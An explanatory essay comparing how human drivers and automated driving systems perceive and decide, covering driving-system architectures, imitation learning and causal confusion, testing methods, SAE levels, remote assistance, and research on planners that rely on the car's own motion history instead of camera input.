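# Why human and machine drivers should not be assumed to reason alike

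## How people and learned systems drive

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. Robotaxis are the best-known use. Engineers build much of an ADS from neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from adjusting a very large number of internal weights to fit examples. Many of those examples are recordings of people driving. The resulting system can stop for a pedestrian or edge around a delivery van much as a person would, and passengers tend to describe it as they would a person, saying that the car "saw" her or "decided" to wait. Whether those words fit depends on what happens in the person and in the ADS between sensing the pedestrian and braking.

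On a residential street with a 25 mph limit, cars are parked along the right-hand kerb. About 30 metres ahead, a child stands between two of them, with only her head and one shoulder showing over a bonnet. She may be waiting for a friend or about to run across.

### The person at the wheel

A human driver sees sharply only in a patch of the street about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. The eyes move this patch about three times a second, resting for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at each stop. Outside it, vision is coarse but good at detecting movement, so a child probably first registers as a flicker at the edge of view. The driver may not notice her at all, because attention is also limited. If the driver does notice, the eyes jump to her, and within a few tenths of a second the driver recognises a child, even if only a head and a shoulder are visible.

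From here, the driver's response depends largely on expectation. The driver knows that children run after balls and that school finished ten minutes ago, and may ease off the accelerator before the child has moved. If she does step out, the driver's foot has to move to the brake. By rough textbook figures, the time from her first step to pressure on the brake is about 0.7 seconds for a driver who is ready and about 1.5 seconds for one taken by surprise. Times vary widely between people, and road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds. At 25 mph the car covers 11 metres every second, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 9 metres, so the ready driver stops in about 17 metres and the surprised one in about 26.

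### The machine, stage by stage

The classical ADS does the same job with a chain of separate programs, starting with the sensors. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses three kinds, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar times reflected laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the street. Cameras pick up colour and writing, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo adds a detailed stored map, so the on-board computer can concentrate on whatever is new. Tesla relies on cameras. The chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in its Model S owner's manual describes neural networks that build a model of the surroundings from cameras on all four sides.

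In the next step, detection, a network turns the raw readings into a list of objects, each with a category, a position, a size and a score for how well the readings fit the category. The half-hidden child returns only a few laser points and fills a small part of one image, so her score as "pedestrian" may start low. Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, so the system treats them as one object with a speed and a heading.

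Motion forecasting estimates the paths that other road users may take in the next few seconds and gives each a probability. For the child, the output might be an 85% chance that she stays put, a 10% chance that she walks along the line of cars and a 5% chance that she steps into the lane. The planner then generates possible paths for the car and scores them for collision risk, traffic law, progress and comfort. Planners generally weigh both the probability and the severity of an outcome, so a 5% chance of a child in the lane can be enough to favour slowing down and moving left. Control software converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. The loop typically repeats ten or more times a second.

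This design is appealing because an engineer can inspect every stage. If the car failed to slow for a child, the engineer can tell from the log whether the detector missed her or the planner gave her too little weight. The drawback is that each stage passes on only what its designers thought to include. A planner that receives a box marked "pedestrian" receives no information about the ball under her arm unless someone added a field for it.

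### Merging the stages

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of separately built stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path. The network does not have to put a labelled box around the child. Anything in the images that helped predict the right path during training, including the ball, can affect the output.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, told a conference that modular code was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design. Wayve, another developer, trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities.

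Waymo also found that a separate module for every job became unmaintainable as its service grew, so it moved to fewer, larger models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, describes two networks that feed a third. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text together, which handles rare scenes where meaning matters more than geometry. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The third network predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Engineers can train all three networks together, but the model still produces explicit objects and lane layouts. A separate validation layer, which is partly AI, uses these to check each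 proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

Waymo says it stops short of a pure end-to-end design because nobody can easily trace how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, adds in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods. Waymo's rivals are pursuing the simpler end-to-end design, so the company has a commercial as well as an engineering stake in this argument.

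Vision-language-action (VLA) models merge the stages in another way. A VLA model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path. On the residential street, it might write that a child between parked cars could enter the road, and output a path that slows the car. A forerunner is EMMA, a Waymo research model. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes it as a large multimodal model that takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs a string of future positions.

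Text is an awkward medium for driving. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "trash bin" and "stalled car" are very different words for things a driver steers around in the same way. Writing out reasoning is also slow. In one result they cite, a research model called OneVL took 4.46 seconds with its reasoning compressed into a few internal tokens, while a comparison model that wrote its reasoning out took 6.58 seconds and had almost the same driving score. At 25 mph, a car would travel 50 and 74 metres in those times, well past the child in both cases. A production team would tune for speed, but Waymo calls VLMs too slow for real-time control and uses them only for hints. Some developers train a model on written reasoning, then have it drive without writing any. When a model does write out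 its reasoning, that text may or may not explain the path the car takes.

### Learning from people and learning from practice

All of these designs need training, and the usual starting point is imitation learning: training a system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as the minimising of

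$$\frac{d(f_w(x_1),\, y_1) + d(f_w(x_2),\, y_2) + \dots + d(f_w(x_N),\, y_N)}{N}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first recorded situation, $y_1$ is what the human driver did in it, and so on through all $N$ examples. The function $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $d$ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the network's action and the person's, often the squared difference. Training adjusts $w$ until the average penalty is small. For the street with the child, $x$ would be the sensor data and $y$ the steering and speed that followed, but the formula has no term for why the driver slowed.

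In reinforcement learning, the system learns from the rewards and penalties its actions receive instead of copying examples. It adjusts its behaviour to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Trial and error on real streets would endanger people, so this training takes place in simulation. Waymo trains its driver this way and uses a second AI model, the Critic, to judge the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving in logs from the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the result before release.

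Waymo's system still learns from human driving, but less than it used to. The company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving and now has far more driverless miles than manual ones, so the system learns partly from its own earlier driving.

### Testing on recordings and testing in a world that answers back

The easiest way to test a driving model is to show it a recording and compare its planned path with what the human driver did. Engineers call this open-loop testing. Suppose the driver in the recording began to slow 30 metres from a child, but the model's planned path has the car slowing only at 20 metres. The test records a difference of some metres between the paths and moves on to the next frame, in which the car is still where the person drove it. The model never has to deal with being 10 metres closer than it should be, and the child behaves exactly as she did in the recording.

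In closed-loop testing, the model's output moves the car, which changes the model's next input. If the model brakes late, the simulated car gets closer to the child, and a good simulator will have her react to it. Tang and colleagues stress that small errors can then build on one another. Their survey includes results from both kinds of test. DriveVLM, tested on recordings, planned paths that were on average 0.40 metres from the human driver's. ORION, tested in an interactive simulator, completed 54.62% of its routes successfully. These numbers can't be used to rank the models because they measure different things, and the first doesn't measure whether DriveVLM would have hit anything.

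Interactive tests depend on how lifelike the simulated road users are. Rahmani and colleagues find that widely used simulators still tend to move surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recordings. Developers are trying to improve on this with generated worlds. Waymo (2026) describes a model that starts from a real event, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continues it with synthetic camera and lidar images.

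### Who is driving: the SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the job.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays responsible |
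| 3 | Drives within stated conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives within stated conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Need not be there |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not be there |

An ADS is a system at Level 3 or above. In driver assistance, which means Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person must watch the road and stay responsible. The levels divide up duties and do not measure skill, so the same model of car can operate at two levels. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator list its two-seat Cybercab both as a Level 4 taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and as a test car with a steering wheel and a supervising driver.

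Even a Level 4 car may receive remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

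Remote driving is different because the distant person controls the vehicle. Tesla told an inquiry by US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The newsletter Changing Lanes groups the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide with Tesla, and puts Zoox, a US robotaxi company, closer to Waymo. Waymo says its staff only advise the car, which may reject the advice. The one exception, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, is that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. They had so far done this only in training.

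### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs a Level 4 service with nobody at the wheel. It operated in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by December it was in 15 markets and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its fleet numbered about 4,000 vehicles in the autumn (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*). California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars entered active construction zones, and in November Waymo paused freeway trips in every US market (Asianet Newsable, *Zero To Sixty*).

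Tesla uses one technology brand for both a driver assistance system and a robotaxi service. Far more people use the driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had 1.48 million active subscriptions in mid-2026, according to a Tesla filing. Despite its name, it does not make the car autonomous or replace the driver, according to Tesla's own web page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. For the robotaxi service, Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October, in six cities in Texas and Florida. That count excludes Tesla's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area because they still have a safety driver, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains.

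In early December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving. It may well have, because Tesla's own counter of driverless miles stood at 3.6 million on 25 October and was rising by about half a million a week, less than half the pace needed to reach 10 million by early December.

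The largest gap in the public record concerns remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for the delay on the connection. Waymo has been more open about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad. But Waymo does not publish its exact fleet sizes, as Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) notes. In a California regulatory filing, it released some data on stopped vehicles while maintaining that such data are confidential in its quarterly reports. Tesla blacked out the description of what happened in all four crash reports on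 Cybercabs with a supervising driver, according to Soha.

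## What it would mean for two drivers to reason alike

Suppose a person and an ADS each drive down the street with the half-hidden child, and both slow to 10 mph as they pass her. Someone watching might say that the two drivers reason alike. This could mean that they do the same things in the same situations, or that they make errors in the same situations. It could also mean that the same features of the street cause both to slow down, so both would act differently if the child were not there. When people talk about a driver's reasons, they usually mean causes.

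Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others. A driver with red-green colour blindness stops at red lights like everybody else, but he may be going by the lamp's position rather than its colour. At ordinary signals, his actions could match other drivers' for years without anyone noticing that they had a different cause. At a junction with a single flashing lamp, where red means stop and amber means proceed with care, he can't use position to tell the two apart, so he may make a mistake that other drivers don't.

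An experimenter can test whether a factor causes a driver's action by changing the factor and seeing whether the action changes. The question of whether two drivers reason alike therefore doesn't depend on whether an ADS understands or experiences anything.

### Counting shared errors

If two drivers each handle 90% of test situations correctly, they might fail on the same 10% or on a different 10%. Error consistency is how far they err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The usual measure is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

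$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The drivers agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives a kappa of 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, and an observed agreement of 0.96 gives 0.14 / 0.18 = 0.78. Over 1,000 situations, the numbers look like this:

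| Observed agreement | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 20 | 160 | 0.11 |
| 0.96 | 80 | 40 | 0.78 |

For a person who has to guess when a driving system will fail, 84% agreement is very different from 96%. In both cases the system fails 100 times. At 96% agreement (a kappa of 0.78), the person would also have failed in 80 of those situations, so the person's sense that a situation looks tricky is a useful warning. At 84% (a kappa of 0.11), the person would have failed in only 20, so most of the system's failures come where the person would have had no trouble.

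Kappa counts two failures as agreement even if one driver braked for nothing and the other didn't brake at all. Two drivers can also fail in the same place for different reasons, as when low sun dazzles a person and saturates a camera. A high kappa is therefore good evidence that two drivers share errors, but it only hints that those errors have the same causes. Kappa is also hard to measure on real roads. If each driver makes a serious error once in 10,000 situations, unrelated errors would coincide once in 100 million, so researchers need collections of cases chosen to be hard.

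### The everyday inference

After a week of uneventful rides, a passenger might reason like this:

1. The car brakes where I would brake.
2. I brake because I see the pedestrian.
3. So the car brakes because it sees the pedestrian.
4. So it will brake for the next one.

The first line is an observation that may well be true of the rides so far. The second is mostly true, although people also brake from habit or because the car in front braked.

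The argument fails at the third line, which follows only if nothing except the pedestrian could have caused the braking on those occasions. But other possible causes may be present along with a pedestrian, such as stripes on the road, a queue slowing ahead, a lower speed limit, or a deceleration that began two seconds earlier. A system that responded to any of these would have braked on many of the same occasions, and the passenger's experience that week would have been the same.

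The prediction in the fourth line depends on the third, so it loses its support too. It could also fail even if the car did brake because of yesterday's pedestrian. Tomorrow's pedestrian may be crouching to tie a shoelace, and whatever the system responded to yesterday may be missing.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying recordings of the same person. Network A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

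The case is an illustration, not a road experiment, but simple arithmetic shows how the fault could go unnoticed in recordings. If a driver brakes once, for three seconds, during a minute recorded at ten images a second, the recording has 600 images. The light in each image reflects what the driver did one image earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the image where the braking starts and in the first image after it ends. It is right in the other 598, or 99.7%. If the network then controls the car using this rule, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started, and the car hits the pedestrian.

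This is causal confusion, which means learning to act on a signal that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the example with the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. While a human drives, the two occur together because of the hazard. Once the network drives, its own actions determine whether the light comes on, so the pattern it relied on no longer holds.

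De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in games. They printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen and trained networks on the result. In Pong, networks that could see the previous move predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than networks that couldn't, but scored worse when they played. For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and collided about twice as often (6.5 times against 3.4). Collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the factor of two is rough.

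In the games, more recordings sometimes fixed the problem and sometimes did not. A scene with $n$ features allows $2^n$ combinations of features that might be the real causes, and many of these fit the recordings equally well. The paper's remedy is to train one network that can run on any combination and then intervene. The researchers either let the network drive with different combinations and compare the results, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the combinations lead to different actions. Both methods provide information that a passenger in the back seat doesn't get from watching.

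### Planners that score well without a camera

In current research models, the car's own recent motion can serve the same role as the brake light. Developers give the planner the car's speed, acceleration and path over the last few seconds because it needs to know the speed to plan a stop. But a car usually does roughly the same thing over the next three seconds as it did over the last three, so a network can do fairly well by extending the recent path.

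The cleanest test comes from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several versions of a vision-language model to output a path, using about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. One version received camera images plus text giving the car's state, recent path and route, while another received only the text. In tests on 14 types of scenario, with 200 examples of each, the text-only version did as well as the one with images, and its planned paths collided slightly less often (2.45% against 2.55% at three seconds). When the researchers instead kept the images and removed the text in a version trained to write out its reasoning, the score on recorded drives fell from 92.56 to 54.56.

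Song and colleagues conclude that a planner with no view of the road avoids collisions by extrapolating from the car's state and history. In a test built from recordings, that history comes from a person who could see the road. If the driver had begun to slow for a red light, the history includes the slowing, and the planner can continue it without any information about the light. The team also ran a simulation in which the planner moved the car, but the other road users only replayed their recorded movements, and the scores cover just three seconds.

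In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) found something similar by a different method. They trained a model with images and withheld them only at test time, on 799 samples. Its average path error fell slightly without the images. They then trained a new version on three million driving questions and on worked examples of reasoning, which reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.37 metres. They argue that this training makes the model rely more on camera images. But their main comparison removes the images only from the original model, so the lower error alone doesn't establish that.

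Interactive tests penalize mistakes more than tests on recordings do. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the image from a VLA model called Impromptu-VLA. Its error rose by 7% on recordings, and its safety score fell by 15% in a simulator that stages dangerous encounters. In one scenario with a stationary car in the way, the model slowed down when it had the image and drove on when it didn't. The image clearly affected its driving, but the model drove poorly either way, colliding in 77% of scenarios with the image and 79% without it. Oddly, scrambling blocks of the image raised the safety score by 8%, which He and colleagues suggest may reflect more cautious driving.

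Other designs depend heavily on their cameras. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports that its driving score halves without camera images, even though lidar remains, and drops to 2.6 when only the language input is left. *PixelPilot* (2026) had a lower path error with images alone (0.71) than with the car's state alone (0.90), while two rival models did better with the car's state alone.

| Work | Measure | With camera images | Without |
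|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Score on recorded drives (higher is better) | 92.58 | 92.92 |
| Song and colleagues | Score in simulation with replayed traffic (higher is better) | 92.60 | 92.54 |
| Li and colleagues | Path error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.59 m | 0.56 m |
| He and colleagues | Path error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.311 m | 0.333 m |
| He and colleagues | Safety score in interactive simulation (higher is better) | 1.555 | 1.328 |
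| *AppleVLM* | Driving score (higher is better) | 59.2 | 29.8 |

A simulated driving test may not reward a driver for looking at the road. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simple highway simulator of a policy that received no input and always chose "slow". It crashed in 3% of episodes. A scripted controller that had the exact positions of the other cars crashed in 37.5% and covered less distance, though the researchers acknowledge that the script was a weak baseline. One of the vision-language models they tested crashed in only one of 12 episodes, which would look like careful driving to anyone judging by crashes alone, but it had chosen "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions.

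Another test flipped the image left to right. A model that steers by what is in the image should then swap its left and right turns, but the best of six models did so only 13% of the time. Two of the same models, combined and checked against mirrored images, could still tell with about 95% accuracy whether there was a hazard close ahead.

In a related experiment, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues left the camera images unchanged but set the speed input of a planner called VAD to zero while the car was moving. Its average path error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. The error of their own design, which they built to depend less on the car's state, rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. A person whose speedometer stuck at zero would still see that the car was moving. But a false speed reading will harm any planner that uses speed properly, so this result can't show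 that either model ignores the road.

These results show that a good score on recorded human driving can have very different causes, including some that have nothing to do with the pedestrian. They don't show that any commercial ADS drives without perceiving its surroundings, since all of these are research models and several take in far less information than a robotaxi does.

### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

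Camera-removal tests leave a puzzle. If a planner ignores an obstacle, the information may never have got into the network, or it may be there without affecting the path. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, a preprint, separated these possibilities in a VLA model called Alpamayo-1.5. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, and measured how much the obstacle changed the plan. In simplified form, the quantity is

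$$\Delta(e) = D\big(q(o_1, e),\; q(o_0, e)\big)$$

where $o_1$ is the camera input with the obstacle, $o_0$ is the same input without it, and $e$ is the car's recent motion, which stays fixed. The function $q$ gives the model's spread of planned paths, and $D$ measures how far apart two spreads are. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the car isn't braking because of the obstacle, whatever else is going on inside it.

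A simple program that read the model's internal image data could distinguish obstacle scenes from empty ones almost perfectly. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, including some in every scene where it stood 8 to 12 metres away. Many of those plans included braking, but too late. Removing the car's motion history changed its planned movement along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For steering, the cameras had much more influence.

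The fault persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking would avoid a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second more than it otherwise would have, but still hit the car in 13. Without changing the trained network, the researchers then added a term to the path generator that pushed plans away from the obstacle's exact position. The model then hit the car in none of the 24 scenes, so it had already been able to brake in time.

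This further complicates the passenger's third line, because "it sees the pedestrian" can be true, in the sense that the information is inside the network, while "it brakes because it sees the pedestrian" is false or only weakly true. Cercola and colleagues also explain that recordings seldom reveal this difference because they contain few examples of a car moving at speed towards a stationary object in its lane, a situation good human drivers rarely get into.

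### Estimation and judgement

Missy Cummings directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre and once advised the US road safety regulator. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that a driving network and a language model both estimate what comes next from patterns in past data. She says a person with judgement can also recognise that the available information is poor, consider what might be out of view, and act with that in mind. In her view, neural networks cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough to act on.

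Her main example is a crash in June 2022 involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car began a left turn across traffic along a workable path. Halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, and the Prius went straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars. A person unsure about the Prius would probably have waited before turning or finished the turn.

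A good reply to this starts from textbook decision theory, in which acting well under uncertainty means weighing each outcome's probability by how bad the outcome would be. A planner that slows for a 5% chance of a child in the lane is doing a version of that. On this view, the Cruise car had a bad forecast, and a forecasting model that ruled out impossible turns would have prevented the crash. A single accident can't show that estimation itself is the problem.

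Cummings's argument is stronger for scenes unlike anything in the training data. A network can output "85% likely to stay put" both for a kind of scene that appeared often in its training data and for one that never did, and the number alone doesn't distinguish them. Engineers can add separate checks for unfamiliar input or have the car request help from a person. The Waymo car that stopped for the school bus in Austin did request help, but the person gave the wrong answer. The claim that no ADS can register uncertainty is therefore too strong. Whether a system does so at the right times has to be tested, and a passenger can't infer it from ordinary rides.

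In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings adds that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of many systems that choose among outputs at random, as chatbots usually do and as Alpamayo-1.5 does when it samples paths. It isn't true of every network, and developers can often turn the randomness off. But even with the randomness setting at zero, de Curtò and colleagues found that one remotely hosted model repeated its answer on only 21% of identical images. In track tests, Cummings's team drove cars at 40 mph towards an inflatable pedestrian a couple of hundred times. She reports that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect it, so a car that brakes for the dummy on one run may not do so on the next.

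### Reasons to expect likeness

The first serious argument for assuming that human and machine drivers reason alike is that the machines learn from people. Human drivers slow down for children on wet and dry roads, at crossings and between parked cars. With enough variety in the examples, the easiest way for a system to predict the slowing may be to detect the children. Alpamayo-1.5 supports part of this argument, since its network did contain information about the obstacle. But the same model shows that imitation can produce the right information without giving it enough influence over the brakes. The argument also weakens as developers rely more on simulation and on their own systems' earlier driving.

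The second argument is that the task itself pushes different drivers towards the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately because there are only so many good ways to form an image. Similarly, a car cannot get through millions of miles of city traffic without responding to pedestrians in some way, which is a good reason to doubt that a robotaxi with a long driverless record works like the blind planner in nuPlan. But this pressure depends on which situations come up. In the highway simulator, it favoured a car that always drove slowly. On real streets, it is strong for everyday crossings and very weak for a scene that occurs once in ten million miles, which is where a passenger would most like to know what the car will do. It also favours any solution that works, and a lidar-based one can work very well without resembling a person's.

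Finally, a car's reasoning matters even to people who care only about its behaviour, because they have observed that behaviour in only some situations and need a basis for predicting the rest. If they knew what the car would do in every possible situation, a difference in causes that never affected its actions would make no practical difference. A large driving record supports a prediction about the average crash rate under similar conditions, and an insurer can use that prediction without a theory of the car's reasons. The record is much less useful for predicting what the car will do at one unusual junction, where it helps to know which features of the scene the car responds to.

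### Why people can assume it of each other

People routinely generalise from small samples of one another's behaviour. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a tiny share of the situations a new driver will meet. An examiner who sees a candidate stop for a man in a red coat assumes that the candidate stopped for the person, not the colour of his coat, and so doesn't check whether the candidate would also stop for a man in a blue one.

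A driving examiner has grounds for assuming that a candidate reasons as the examiner does. The candidate has the same kind of eyes and brain, and spent about seventeen years among people before learning to drive. Both know that a car can kill someone, and both would be hurt in a crash. If the candidate does something strange, the examiner can ask why and compare the answer with others heard over a lifetime. People also have a very long record of predicting each other successfully. The assumption still fails sometimes, as with a colour-blind driver, but people know many of the exceptions and can test for them.

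Most of the grounds for assuming that two people reason alike when they drive do not apply to an automated driving system (ADS). Its sensors differ from human senses, it did not grow up as a person, and it has no injury to fear in a crash. It may have learned from human driving, which is a real similarity, but it learned what people did with the controls, not their reasons. Some systems can give reasons for their actions when asked, but those answers need to be tested before anyone relies on them. The remaining ground is a track record, which a developer can build up for a machine as for a person. However, that record applies only to a particular system in particular conditions, and a software update can quickly change the system.

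Cars running the same software on the same sensors are far more alike than any two people are. If one fails to brake for a crouching pedestrian, the others will probably fail the same way until somebody changes the software.

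## What each driver perceives

A driver travelling at 25 mph on the residential street covers 55 metres in five seconds. In that time, the driver's small area of sharp vision rests in about 15 places. The driver has to divide those 15 looks among the mirrors, the speedometer, a cyclist ahead and every gap between parked cars.

Human drivers choose where to look largely by what they expect to see. Someone who has driven past many schools checks the gaps between parked cars because children come out of them. New drivers tend to watch the road just ahead of the car and check their mirrors less often than experienced drivers. Expectation lets people drive with only a small area of sharp vision, but it also makes them least likely to look where hazards seldom appear.

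### The field of safe travel

In 1938 the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks proposed two ideas for thinking about what a driver learns from looking at the road, according to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions*. The minimum stopping zone is the distance the car would need to stop if the driver braked hard now. The field of safe travel is the road ahead as the driver perceives it, bounded by possible hazards. Driving is safe as long as the field is longer than the stopping zone.

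If a driver thinks a child 30 metres ahead might step out, the field of safe travel ends at 30 metres. A surprised driver needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, so the car could just stop in time. At 35 mph the same driver would need about 41 metres, and would have to slow down or move over to restore the margin.

The field depends on what the driver has noticed. For a driver who has missed the child, the field extends to the end of the street, and 35 mph feels safe. The counterpart in an ADS is the space its planner treats as free, which depends on what the detector has found.

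### Judging time to collision

A driver also needs some sense of how soon the car will reach things. People can't measure distance or speed directly, but in 1976 the psychologist David Lee pointed out that they may not have to. The image of an object grows as the car approaches, and its size divided by its rate of growth gives the time left:

$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} \approx \frac{W/Z}{Wv/Z^2} = \frac{Z}{v}$$

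$\theta$ is the angle the object takes up in the driver's view, and $\dot\theta$ is how fast that angle grows. $W$ is the object's width, $Z$ is its distance, and $v$ is the closing speed, assumed constant.

Suppose a van 2 metres wide is parked 44 metres ahead and the car is doing 11 metres per second. The van takes up 2/44 = 0.0455 radians (2.6 degrees) of the driver's view, and this angle grows by 2 × 11/44² = 0.0114 radians per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 4 seconds, which is the time the car will take to reach the van (44/11). The width cancels out, so the driver doesn't need to know how big the van is.

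The method works poorly at long range because the image's growth rate falls with the square of the distance. By rough laboratory estimates, people start to notice the growth at about 0.003 radians per second. A driver doing 70 mph towards a stationary car 1.8 metres wide reaches that threshold about 137 metres away, with 4.4 seconds left. Stopping from 70 mph takes about 117 metres for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and about 148 metres for one who takes 2.5. Without brake lights or other clues, the driver who reacts more slowly would notice too late to stop in time.

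Radar measures closing speed directly from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres. A camera-only system has to estimate both from images, so in this respect it is closer to a person, although unlike a person it processes every part of every image.

### Looking without seeing

People can look at something without seeing it. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Something similar probably causes many crashes in which a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle and then tells the police that the road looked clear.

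In other crashes, the driver looks in the wrong place for a sensible reason. In a 1998 study, Mikko Räsänen and Heikki Summala examined collisions between cars and bicycles in Finland. In the most common type at cycle crossings, a driver was turning right and a cyclist came from the right along a cycle track. These drivers tended to look left, where the cars come from, and only 11% noticed the cyclist before the impact. In contrast, 68% of the cyclists had noticed the car, and nearly all of those expected the driver to give way.

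When two road users approach a collision at steady speeds on straight paths, each stays at the same angle in the other's view. There is little sideways movement to catch the driver's eye, and a windscreen pillar can hide a bicycle for almost the whole approach.

### From sensor readings to labelled objects

An ADS doesn't have to choose where to look. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried a rooftop lidar that covered every direction to a range of over 100 metres, according to the NTSB. It also had eight radars and eleven cameras. Sensors like these give a cyclist coming from the right as much coverage as a car coming from the left.

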